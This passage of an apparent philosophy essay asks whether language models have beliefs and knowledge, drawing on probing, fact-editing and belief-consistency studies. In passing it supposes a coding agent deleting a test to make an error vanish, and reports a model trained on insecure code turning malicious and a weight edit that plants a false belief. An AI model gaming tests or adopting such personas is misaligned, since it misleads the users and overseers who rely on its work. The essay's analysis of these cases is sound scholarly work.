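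This record is some evidence that models understand questions, but much weaker evidence than a 99% success rate would suggest. Until recently, only people could hold a long and sensible conversation, so fluent conversation was an excellent sign of a mind. Developers now train models on an enormous amount of human writing, which would make them fluent whether or not it also gave them minds. Similarly, a cashier who never confuses banknotes with bus tickets may still accept a good forgery. Cappelen and Dever respond to the related worry that we detect people rather than minds by noting that we readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very different bodies. That suggests we don't rely on bodies to detect minds, but we may still rely on language.

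*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) objects instead that Cappelen and Dever leave unexplored what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be. They do discuss goals more generally. They think training can give a network aims in much the way that evolutionary history gives a heart the function of pumping blood, since training strengthens the settings that score well. By this reasoning, a network trained on human writing comes to aim at truth, because people mostly try to write what is true. But the same training also strengthens settings that reproduce fiction and common mistakes, so it does not clearly favour truth over plausibility. Goals are easier to investigate in a coding agent than in a chatbot, because one can compare the agent's supposed goal with what it does to the files.

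### Libraries and new names

A language model may be more like a library than a librarian. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has called language models a cultural technology, like printing, that passes on what people have already written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this idea into a view they call bibliotechnism, according to which language models transmit information but have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

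Models write sentences that nobody has written before, which is an obvious difficulty for bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can explain how those sentences have meaning. If a photocopier copies a page about Shakespeare by accident, the words on the copy still refer to Shakespeare, because of their connection with what the author wrote. A program that randomly swaps the names in sentences from books might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and new but still means something, because both the words and the way they fit together come from human writing. Language models also take their words from human writing, and they reliably preserve its intelligibility. If they learned from gibberish, they would produce gibberish. So the coding agent's commands could be meaningful even if the agent means nothing by them.

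New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for the person, and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and died in the reaction against the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. In other examples, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and then describes them by name. According to a standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing.

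A bibliotechnist could try to find the intention in some human being. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates and find problems with each:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training. Models without this stage of training can apparently invent names too.
- The model's creators. They might have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are.
- The person who wrote the prompt. A random process could have produced the same prompt.
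- The reader. Readers can also find a sentence in marks that the wind has made in sand, but those marks don't refer to anything.

They think the appeal to readers is the most promising of these, but they also have some sympathy for the view that "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer to anyone. They conclude only that new names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

Coding agents often invent names. The agent could have named its new file prices_restored.csv and used that name in later commands. But this is a weaker example than Marion Starlight, because the file system links the name to the file regardless of what anyone intends.

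Lederman and Mahowald's other argument starts from interpretationism. They judge an explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of situations it covers, and how easily people can derive predictions from it. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is a poor explanation by these standards, since we have no independent way to tell when the apple will want this. ELIZA's behaviour is also better explained without beliefs, because a description of its stored replies predicts both its mistakes and its successes.

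If you tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask for a list of facts about Lu, it may write that Lu teaches students and reads French. A complete explanation of this output would involve the training data and billions of weights, and nobody could use it to make a prediction by hand. We can predict the list much more easily by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. This explanation still works if the model invents a detail. If it writes without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if it contradicted itself about everything, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

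The programmer is in the same position. She can predict that the agent will recreate the file by supposing that it believes the file is missing, but she couldn't do so by working through the network's calculations.

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita (2026) objects that interpretationism attributes mental states too freely. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying that it wants to clean the flat, but in DeVita's view that explanation doesn't correspond to reality. Interpretationists can answer that a short description of the vacuum cleaner's program predicts its movements at least as easily and more accurately. Nobody has such a description for a large language model.

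### Looking for representations inside models

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look inside models as well as at what they write. They survey the main philosophical theories of representation and draw out five conditions, all of which they think language models meet:

- The system's internal states carry information about the world.
- Those states affect what the system does.
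- The system uses them in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
- Relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent.
- The states have their role because of some process of selection, such as evolution or training.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a description of the board. The researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The probes might have computed the position from a record of the moves in the activations, so the researchers also altered the activations to represent a different position. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

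The network had not just memorised games, either. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. The researchers trained the network without any of the games that began with one of those moves, and Goldstein and Levinstein report that it did just as well on those games.

The evidence for the other conditions comes from other models. When GPT-3 was given examples that paired shades of red with numerical colour codes, it could predict the codes for shades of blue, which suggests that its representations of colours mirror the relations between the colours themselves. As for selection, training keeps the weights that reduce errors. Training adjusts weights deliberately, whereas mutations are random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters.

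These results make it hard to maintain that language models contain only associations between words. However, no single model in the survey has passed every test. Othello-GPT is a small network trained on only one game, and much of the evidence about colours and places comes from models that developers have long since replaced. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention contrary results. Othello-GPT may choose its moves by thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles, and some models that learned "A is B" could not infer that B is A.

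Belief requires more than representation. A street map represents a town but doesn't believe anything about it. Suppose researchers found activations in the coding agent that recorded whether prices.csv was missing, and that changing them made the agent skip recreating the file. That would be good evidence that the agent represents the file's absence. For the agent to believe that the file is missing, this representation would also have to combine with goals to guide what the agent does.

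### Goals that come from someone else

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have stable enough dispositions to act. They find coding agents striking because these agents divide a task into parts, write and correct code, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as having beliefs about the code, a desire to do what the user asked, and a plan. But they see three complications: the agent's goals come from the user, it begins each session without memory of the last, and its training and instructions may conflict.

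The first two complications don't seem to undermine the explanation of why the agent recreated the file. An employee whose manager told her to fix the test could recreate a file because it was missing, even if she had no interest of her own in the test. A person with severe amnesia could spend an afternoon looking for a file and have good reasons for each step.

The third and more serious complication is that language models sometimes behave very differently after a slight change in the wording of a request. If the programmer had written "make the error go away" and the agent had deleted the test, it would be less clear that the agent wanted the program to work when it recreated the file.

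Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is that each session is a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals, so differences between sessions are no more surprising than differences between people. The other is that a model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply needs independent evidence of what the model believes. Without it, one could explain any answer by calling the model insincere, and the explanation would predict nothing.

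*AI Wellbeing* (2025) is more confident, concluding that a wide range of theories of belief and desire imply that agents built on language models can have both. The main exceptions are theories that require an internal organisation like ours. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the question as largely empirical, taking beliefs to be representations of how things are and desires to be representations of how things should become. Researchers can measure stability.

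### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could predict how a model answers many different prompts about the same thing. They used three kinds of yes-or-no question:

- Does this patient have chronic kidney disease? The model sees details such as age, weight and medical history from a US national health survey.
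- Is this player a werewolf? In the game of Werewolf, players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are. The model sees the game so far from the point of view of a player who is not a werewolf.
- Did people in one condition of a survey experiment score higher on average than people in the other? The model sees the materials that each group saw.

Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases of each kind and gave nine models 16 prompts about every case. In three prompts, they asked how likely the answer was to be yes, to be given as a number, on a verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as one of five ranges. In the other 13, they asked for a decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. In four, they told the model to say yes if the probability was above a certain threshold, in four they offered it a bet, and in four they told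 it how much worse one kind of error would be than the other.

They designed the last 12 prompts to match. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when *r* × *p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/(*r* + 1). The same threshold applies if missing a case is *r* times as bad as screening someone who doesn't have the disease. The last column of the table shows what a consistent model would do if its degree of belief were 0.15.

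| Threshold | Matching bet | Cost of missing a case, compared with needless screening | Choice at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Win 19 or lose 1 | 19 times | Yes |
| 10% | Win 9 or lose 1 | 9 times | Yes |
| 20% | Win 4 or lose 1 | 4 times | No |
| 33.3% | Win 2 or lose 1 | 2 times | No |

The analysis assumes that behind a model's 16 answers about a case there is one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, which represents its degree of belief. For each decision prompt,

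log [Pr(yes) / Pr(no)] = α + β × log [*z* / (1 − *z*)],

where β is positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The values of α and β can differ between prompts but not between cases. Together they fix the point at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β determines how sharply its answers change around that point. If the point is 10% and *z* is 0.15, the model says yes about 61% of the time when β is 1, and about 91% of the time when β is 5.

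Smolin and Wilder fitted these equations on some of the cases and tested them on others. In the test, they estimated *z* from a model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict all 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the three answers from the decisions.

One measure of success was concordance. For a yes-or-no decision, this is how often the prediction gives a higher chance of "yes" to a case where the model said yes than to one where it said no. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 across the three domains, and the predictions accounted for about 60 to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

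Further checks strengthen the result. For the best models, predictions remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on two domains and tested them on the third, or fitted them on two ways of posing the decision and tested them on another. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the probability they wrote when asked for one gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all their other answers combined.

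The weaker models often shifted their thresholds when the wording changed, and many were more reluctant to say yes when a decision took the form of a bet. These shifts were largely absent from GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder tested for them.

The experiment measures consistency, not accuracy. A model that got every patient's risk backwards could score just as well if its bets and screening decisions matched its estimates, so the scores are not evidence that models know anything about kidneys. A simple medical risk calculator that compared its estimate with a threshold would also be very consistent, though nobody would say it had beliefs. Unlike the calculator, the same language model handles patients, games and experiments without being programmed with a rule for any of them. But the models answered only one-off questions, and Smolin and Wilder say longer tasks still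 need testing. An agent can take hundreds of steps to fix a program, and it might not keep following a goal for that long even if it does so for one answer.

### If interpretationism is true, and if it is false

If interpretationism is true, these results directly support the claim that the most capable models have beliefs, rather than just being evidence of a hidden state, because a degree of belief makes good sense of how those models answer the questions. The models also need desires, but the prompts gave them goals in the form of bets and costs, much as the programmer gave the coding agent its goal. So an interpretationist has good reason to accept R, at least for short tasks. K then follows by the global requirement, while the weaker version implies only that the models are able to know some things.

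A similar experiment could test the explanation of the missing file. Researchers could give an agent mixed evidence about whether the file exists, ask how likely the file is to be missing, and offer bets on whether it is. They could then check whether the same degree of belief predicts when the agent recreates the file and when it looks for it elsewhere.

If interpretationism is false, a system might have no beliefs and still behave exactly as if it did. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. For someone who thinks beliefs are internal representations with the right role, the experiment shows what those representations would need to explain. Researchers would then need to do work like that done on Othello-GPT to find out whether a model has an internal state that corresponds to *z* and guides all 16 answers.

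DeVita would describe the results in other terms, because he thinks words such as "belief" imply the psychology of living things. He proposes the neutral term "B-state" for a process that takes a query, draws on stored information, and gives an output with a level of certainty between 0 and 1. He also discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that language models have "quasi-beliefs", which play some of the same role in explaining behaviour but may not be real beliefs. The number *z* could measure either B-states or quasi-beliefs. If it does, the results leave R undecided and don't settle which of the two opposite arguments about the coding agent is right.

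Still, a B-state that responds to evidence and guides bets, reports and decisions does much of what a belief does. Anyone who denies that it's a belief needs to explain what is missing and why that matters to acting for reasons. Pointing out that it doesn't occur in a brain isn't enough. The results also count against one form of the plausible-text explanation, whether or not interpretationism is true. If a model wrote whatever sounded plausible after each prompt, and nothing connected its answers, its reports about likelihood couldn't be used to predict its bets.

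### What holds the belief

If there is a belief that prices.csv is missing, it isn't obvious what holds it, because the same network may be serving thousands of other users at that moment. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the main candidates.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network as its design and weights define it | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
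| Physical instance | The hardware that runs the model | One conversation can move between machines, and one machine can handle many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | A change of model ends it, even if the conversation goes on |
| Thread | The whole conversation, even if the model changes | Its internal states do not survive a change of model |
| Persona | A stable character that a model adopts | Not every role that a model plays is stable enough |

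The model is unlikely to be what holds the belief about the file, since its weights contain nothing about this programmer's folder. In another conversation, the same model may be working on a project that does have a prices.csv. The model is a more plausible holder of general beliefs, if it has any. For example, it could have learned in training that a program may stop when it can't find a file, and every conversation can draw on that.

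Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is the strongest of the candidates other than personas. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that almost nothing except the written text connects one step of a conversation with the next, so no single mind lasts through it. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a network stores intermediate results for every token and uses them to compute later tokens. When Claude had to write a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it", activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude wrote the line's first word and influenced the line until Claude reached "rabbit". If another model had taken over halfway through the line, it would have received only the text and might have ended on "habit". They therefore conclude that a conversation which changes models contains one mind after another. Moving the same model to another machine is less disruptive because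 the model recomputes almost the same intermediate results.

Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's probabilities depend on the particular conversation. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The probabilities given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than probabilities given after the same piece. So instances of a model seem to start with similar beliefs and diverge as they reason.

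Personas complicate the question of whether models have beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects, as if it had taken on a different character. They also report a finding that the internal signal for whether a claim is true changes with the persona. If so, a persona may change what the model represents as true as well as what it says. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly warns that models' beliefs are much less stable than those of people or animals, and that they readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

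An actor who plays someone looking for a lost letter doesn't believe that the letter is lost, and backstage he can say where it is. One could test a coding agent similarly by asking it to play a programmer who is sure that a missing file, prices.csv, is still in the folder. If the agent wrote that the file was there but recreated it anyway, the belief that the file was missing would seem to belong to the conversation and not to the character. If it stopped recreating the file, we would have some reason to attribute beliefs to the character.

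To explain an action by the agent's reasons, we have to attribute the belief, the goal and the action to the same thing. In the original example, the folder listing, the programmer's request and the commands are all in the conversation, so the virtual instance is the natural choice. Its ability to interpret an error message comes from weights that it shares with every other conversation, but this is no reason to deny that the ability is its own, since people also get many of their abilities from genes and teachers that they share with others.

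## When a language model's true belief would count as knowledge

If the coding agent believes that prices.csv is missing, and it is, the agent has a true belief. But the agent might have listed the wrong folder and found no prices.csv there either. Its belief would then be true only by luck. So even if language models have beliefs, we still have to ask when their true beliefs would count as knowledge.

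We could apply the tests for knowledge that we use for people, or we could define a kind of knowledge specific to language models. Models will meet a definition made for them more easily. But such a definition helps us explain their behaviour as reasoned action only if the states it describes can guide action as beliefs do, and if it excludes states that are false or true only by luck.

### Instrumental knowledge

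The philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim think language models have "instrumental knowledge", which a model gains by using next-word prediction as an instrument. They think models might also have some of the "worldly" knowledge that people have. *LLMs don't know anything*, by Goddu, Noë and Thompson, responds to the argument that a model's appropriate outputs are evidence that it has inferred the structure of its task, and that this structure may reflect the causes at work in the real world.

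We can compare this proposal with the three traditional conditions for knowledge:

- **Belief.** The nearest thing to believing that p is having inferred a task structure that includes p, and using it to choose words.
- **Truth.** The nearest thing to truth is a match between the task structure and the part of the world that the text is about.
- **Justification.** The nearest thing to justification is success at the task, since the appropriate outputs are the evidence that the model has inferred the structure.

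The first condition changes the most. A belief that explains reasoned action has to be available for whatever the agent wants to do, as the walker's belief about the café is. A task structure might be much narrower. Suppose a model does well on multiple-choice questions about rivers because it has learned that the longest option is usually correct. It has inferred a real structure and produces appropriate outputs, but that structure is a pattern in how exams are written, so it wouldn't help the model plan a canal trip.

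In other cases, the structure of the task matches the structure of the world. To continue the record of a debugging session well, a model has to keep track of which files exist. If it can use the same information to recreate a file, rename one or tell the programmer what went wrong, that information functions as an ordinary belief. Calling the belief "instrumental" then describes only how the model acquired it. So some instrumental knowledge could explain reasoned action, but we can't tell from a good score on a task whether a model has that kind.

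Goddu and colleagues object that the proposal treats language models as agents when they are only models. Meteorologists use computer models whose structure mirrors the weather, and nobody thinks those programs know it will rain. The objection seems right about a network by itself, but it is weaker against a coding agent, which uses what its network represents to change files and check the results.

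### Tacit knowledge and the Eiffel Tower

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) borrows a notion of tacit knowledge that Martin Davies (not the Davies who wrote about explanationism) developed in 1990. It lies between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A program has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and looks it up, and merely conforms to the rule if its outputs match it. Conformity is a weak condition because the same behaviour can match many rules. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform both to a rule about pointed ears and to one about slitted pupils, and its answers alone may not show which feature it relies on.

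A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nobody wrote the rule into it, but a structure inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour. Davies sets three constraints:

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs represent something.
- **Causal systematicity.** A single mechanism handles all the inputs that concern the same fact.
- **Syntactic structure.** Those inputs share some property that sends them to that mechanism.

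Suppose two networks correctly complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and similar sentences. One has memorised each sentence separately, while the other uses one mechanism for all of them. They give the same answers, but an experimenter can tell them apart by altering them, because changing one memorised sentence in the first network affects only that sentence, while changing the shared mechanism in the second affects every sentence about where the tower is.

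Davies thought that neural networks of this type could not meet the third constraint, because they represent a word slightly differently in each context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee", so no single property marks all the inputs about coffee. Budding proposes a weaker constraint. Language models give words with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, and Budding argues that this similarity is enough to send related inputs through the same mechanism.

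The main evidence comes from an experiment on GPT-J, an early language model, that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They first disrupted the model's activations so that it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Then they restored the activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the right answer back. Certain modules in the middle layers were especially important. They treated such a module as a store that pairs a key, such as "Eiffel Tower", with a value that includes the tower's location. They calculated a new value for Rome and changed the weights so that the key retrieved it.

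After edits like this, the model also gave the new answer to differently worded prompts, and most of its unrelated answers stayed the same. When an edit changed the tower's location to Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Budding takes these results as preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge. However, Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work and found that edits elsewhere in the model were about as effective, so the tracing method may not show where a model stores a fact. Budding suggests that the mechanism might be spread over several layers.

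Davies's constraints, however, don't include truth. After the experimenters edit the model to place the tower in Rome, it meets the constraints for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as well as it met them for Paris before. That sentence is false, so the model doesn't know it in the sense that the local requirement uses. Budding acknowledges a dispute about whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge, and says that it may not even count as belief, since tacit states often operate only in special circumstances, such as forming a sentence. The detail about the Brandenburg Gate suggests that the edited state is more widely useful than that. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-J had something like a belief about the tower than that it had knowledge.

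### Five definitions from 2024

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. *The Epistemological AI Turn* (Krzanowski and Lipińska, 2026) lists the five resulting types and describes some of them. The table applies each type to two edited models. The first was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In the second, the edit changed a painting's location to one that someone chose at random and that happened to be correct.

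| Type | What "the model knows that p" requires | False edit | Lucky true edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge | A true belief that p | No | Yes |
| j-knowledge | A true belief with justification | No | Depends on what justifies a model's belief |
| g-knowledge | Generating the statement that p, whether or not it is true or justified | Yes | Yes |
| v-knowledge | A belief that comes from intellectual virtue | No | No |
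| p-knowledge | Success in prediction | No, if the predictions concern the real tower | Yes, for predictions about where to find the painting |

As Krzanowski and Lipińska describe it, g-knowledge is not knowledge in any ordinary sense. A true belief is not enough for knowledge either, since it may be a lucky guess. Only the definition that appeals to virtue clearly excludes the second edit, but it's hard to say what intellectual virtue would be in a network. It might just be a disposition to form beliefs in ways that usually lead to the truth, which would be close to reliability.

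Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions of knowledge they preferred and whether language models can know things. The results show what these experts thought in 2024, in the period of GPT-4, which developers have since replaced several times. The survey could help settle what people mean by "know", but not whether a model released in 2026 meets the standard.

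### The case against

Krzanowski and Lipińska argue that language models have no knowledge in the traditional sense because they fail all three conditions:

- To believe something is to assent to it in thought, which only people and some animals can do.
- To be justified is to have reasons. A model that writes out its intermediate steps may show how it formed an answer, but not why the answer is right.
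- Training rewards a model for predicting text, not for tracking the truth. Some researchers have found internal signals that seem to mark statements as true, but developers can also train a model to treat falsehoods as true.

They conclude that saying a model knows anything is a category mistake. Models instead have "knowledgeS", or simulated knowledge, which consists of patterns that link pieces of text. It may contain more information than any person could learn, but it has no direct connection with the world.

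We are setting aside the point about belief. Their point about truth confuses believing what is true, which knowledge requires, with caring about the truth, which it doesn't. A bored pupil who memorises the kings of England only to pass an exam still knows who they were. Someone could train a model to believe falsehoods, but that is no objection either, because people can bring up a child to believe them too.

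The objection about justification is more serious, but it relies on a standard that people often fail to meet. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia have forgotten where they learned it and could not give any reason beyond remembering it. Krzanowski and Lipińska mention reliabilism, which would explain why these people have knowledge. On this theory, a true belief can be knowledge if it comes from a dependable process, whether or not the believer can give reasons for it. They accept that this could allow animals and machines to have knowledge, but they limit their own argument to the traditional definition. If the dog at the door knows that its owner is home, some theory of this kind is probably right, and we need to find out how dependable models are.

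### One question in two hundred wordings

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia using 100 plain wordings, such as "What is Australia's capital?", and 100 misleading ones, such as "I'm flying to Sydney to see the parliament. Remind me, what's the capital?" The model answers correctly for 96 of the plain wordings and 60 of the misleading ones. Does it know that Canberra is the capital?

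If *m* is the share of misleading wordings among the questions people ask, the model's overall chance of being right is

0.96 × (1 − *m*) + 0.60 × *m* = 0.96 − 0.36*m*.

The model is right 94.2% of the time if 5% of the questions are misleading, but only 78% of the time if half of them are. The model itself is the same in both cases. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. We can describe the process behind a belief in many ways, and its reliability depends on the description we choose.

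Nor does a percentage settle the matter when everyone uses plain wordings, since the lottery cases showed that even a much higher probability can fall short of knowledge. It matters more where the mistakes come from. There are at least two possibilities:

- The model always fails on the same four plain wordings, perhaps because they contain an odd spelling, and always succeeds on the other 96.
- The model has a 4% chance of failing each time, whatever the wording.

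In the first case, a model that receives one of the 96 good wordings could not easily have gone wrong, so its answer is a good candidate for knowledge. In the second case, the model has a small chance of error every time it answers. We could tell the cases apart by asking each question four times. The first model would answer 96% of the plain wordings correctly all four times, while the second would do so for only about 85%, since 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.85.

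A person who knows that Australia's capital is Canberra may still answer "Sydney" to a misleadingly worded question and correct herself a moment later. If the model's 40 mistakes all repeat the city in the question, and it gives the right answer when someone asks "Are you sure?" without suggesting another city, it may have known all along. If it keeps defending Sydney, or names Perth in one conversation and Melbourne in another, we have less reason to think its answers come from one stable belief. Hyman, who treats knowledge as an ability, could also say that one may still have an ability despite occasionally failing to use it.

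A model may miss a small change to a familiar problem because the usual answer is so dominant, even when the change makes that answer nonsensical. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) calls this "overshadowing". In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three closed doors, and the host opens another with no prize behind it. The contestant should then switch to the remaining door. If a model gives the same advice when all the doors are made of glass and the contestant can see the prize, it has learned what people usually write about the puzzle but has not taken account of the changed situation. Its correct answers to the usual version are then weaker evidence that it knows why switching works.

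*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, makes a similar comparison with real models. It gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related prompts. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and could get every group right on at least one try. But they succeeded consistently across repeated tries and related prompts for an average of only 85.8% of the groups. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%.

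The gap between sometimes succeeding and always succeeding ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models, so an average over many tries can hide large differences in reliability. However, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception problems, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. A person with poor eyesight might make the same mistake and still know a great deal about other things. The overall scores therefore give too pessimistic a picture of what the best models know from text.

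Krzanowski and Lipińska warn that even an error rate of 0.5% can be harmful when people use a model for therapy or medical diagnosis. Most philosophers would take this as a reason to check what the model says, but not to deny that it knows. But if Fantl and McGrath are right that knowledge can depend on what is at stake, a model might know a fact when answering a quiz question but not when a patient's treatment depends on it.

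### False answers and admitting ignorance

A model can become more dependable without learning anything new if it declines to answer when it would probably be wrong. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions from the company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models fail to do this. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains that, of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, its "hallucination rate" is the share to which it gave a false answer instead of declining to answer. In June 2026, this rate was 28% for GLM-5.2, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

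*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a much lower figure from November, when Google's model had the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The test had been updated by then, so the November results may not be strictly comparable with June's.

A hallucination rate of 4.2% does not mean that 4.2% of the model's answers are false. Suppose three models each answer 45 of 100 questions correctly and differ only in their hallucination rates.

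| Hallucination rate | Right answers | False answers | Questions declined | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 45 | 2.3 | 52.7 | 95% |
| 28% | 45 | 15.4 | 39.6 | 75% |
| 86% | 45 | 47.3 | 7.7 | 49% |

If their answers express beliefs, all three models have the same number of true beliefs. But an answer from the first model is very likely to be true, while an answer from the third is about as likely to be false as true. If the third model forms all its beliefs in the same way, its true ones look like lucky guesses.

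A language model may not form all its beliefs in the same way, though. A student who answers every question on an exam may know half of the answers and guess the rest. Her guesses don't stop her from knowing the other answers, but they make it hard for anyone else to tell which ones to trust. The same could be true of a model that hallucinates often.

The model's confidence might separate the two groups. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise for other levels. If the model in the Canberra example were 96% confident after plain wordings and 60% confident after misleading ones, it would be well calibrated on both, and it could decline to answer when its confidence fell too low. If it were 95% confident in every case, its confidence would not distinguish its weak answers from its strong ones. Smolin and Wilder's results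 don't show which case real models are closer to, because their experiment measured consistency, not accuracy.

False answers still cause trouble in practice. Voss mentions a public tracker that by June 2026 had recorded 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. The increase probably reflects how many more lawyers were using AI, as well as how often it was wrong.

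### Gettier cases for models

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table at a café next Monday. The agent reads on the café's official website that it closes on Mondays, so it books for Tuesday. But the page is three years old, and the café now opens on Mondays. It will be closed next Monday only because of a burst pipe. The agent's belief that the café will be closed that day is true, and the agent has good grounds for it, since official websites are usually right about opening hours. But the agent is right by luck, like the person who reads the time from a stopped clock.

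This example closely resembles the original case of Edmund and the ice. The agent would have avoided Monday even if no pipe had burst, so the café's closure had nothing to do with its choice. Anyone who denies that Edmund stays off the ice because it is thin should also deny that the agent booked for Tuesday because the café would be closed on Monday. The agent booked for Tuesday because it believed that the café would be closed on Monday.

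In a second case, the belief comes from the model's weights. Suppose a prankster uses the method from the Eiffel Tower experiment to make a model say that a painting from a Paris museum is in Rome. The prankster doesn't know that the museum has just lent the painting to a gallery in Rome. The edited model answers "Rome" to all 100 plain wordings of the question and all 100 misleading ones.

This model is more consistent than the one we asked about Canberra, and its answer is true. It also meets Davies's constraints for tacit knowledge. Yet it doesn't know where the painting is. If the painting had stayed in Paris, the model would have been just as consistent but always wrong. So consistency across wordings, which is what most tests of reliability measure, cannot be enough for knowledge. We also have to consider how the model acquired the belief.

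Training also changes a model's weights without consulting the model, but unlike the prank, it can connect the model's answers to the facts. Books and websites mostly say the Eiffel Tower is in Paris because it is in Paris. If the French had built it in Lyon, those texts would say Lyon, and a model trained on them would too. A long chain of observation and testimony connects the tower to the model's answer, much as one connects it to the belief of someone who has only read about it. No such chain connects the loan of the painting to the prankster's edit. The connection between training and fact may also be missing for a common misconception, or for a detail that only a novelist ever wrote down.

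### The Unique Games Conjecture

When a model answers questions about capitals and cafés, a sceptic can say that any knowledge belongs to the people who wrote the texts. But on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that no person had written down, an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) describes how it appeared among 372 new mathematical results. The conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot, implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard method of approximation. If a problem is NP-hard, no fast algorithm can solve it unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

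The day after the release, nobody seemed to have understood the proof yet. Aaronson quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper nearly impossible to read without AI help, and its citations often irrelevant. She also thought it introduced an entirely new kind of code, built by a strange recursive construction. When she asked OpenAI's Astra for reasonable versions of the main claims about one component, it produced them by combining claims from all over the paper.

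Suppose the system that produced the proof believes the conjecture. The belief is true, but the usual test for luck needs care here. A mathematical truth could not have been false, so even someone who believed the conjecture because of a coin toss would have a belief that couldn't have been false. We should ask instead whether forming beliefs in the same way could easily have led to a false one.

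A checker can greatly reduce how often an agent is wrong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model writes a correct proof in one attempt out of 50, and that a checker accepts every correct proof and one in a million faulty ones. In 50 million attempts, the checker will accept 1 million correct proofs and 49 of the 49 million faulty ones, so 99.995% of the accepted proofs are correct. An agent that believed whatever the model first wrote would be wrong 98% of the time, while an agent using the same model that believed only what the checker accepted would almost never be wrong, so if either agent knows that the theorem is true, it is the one with the checker.

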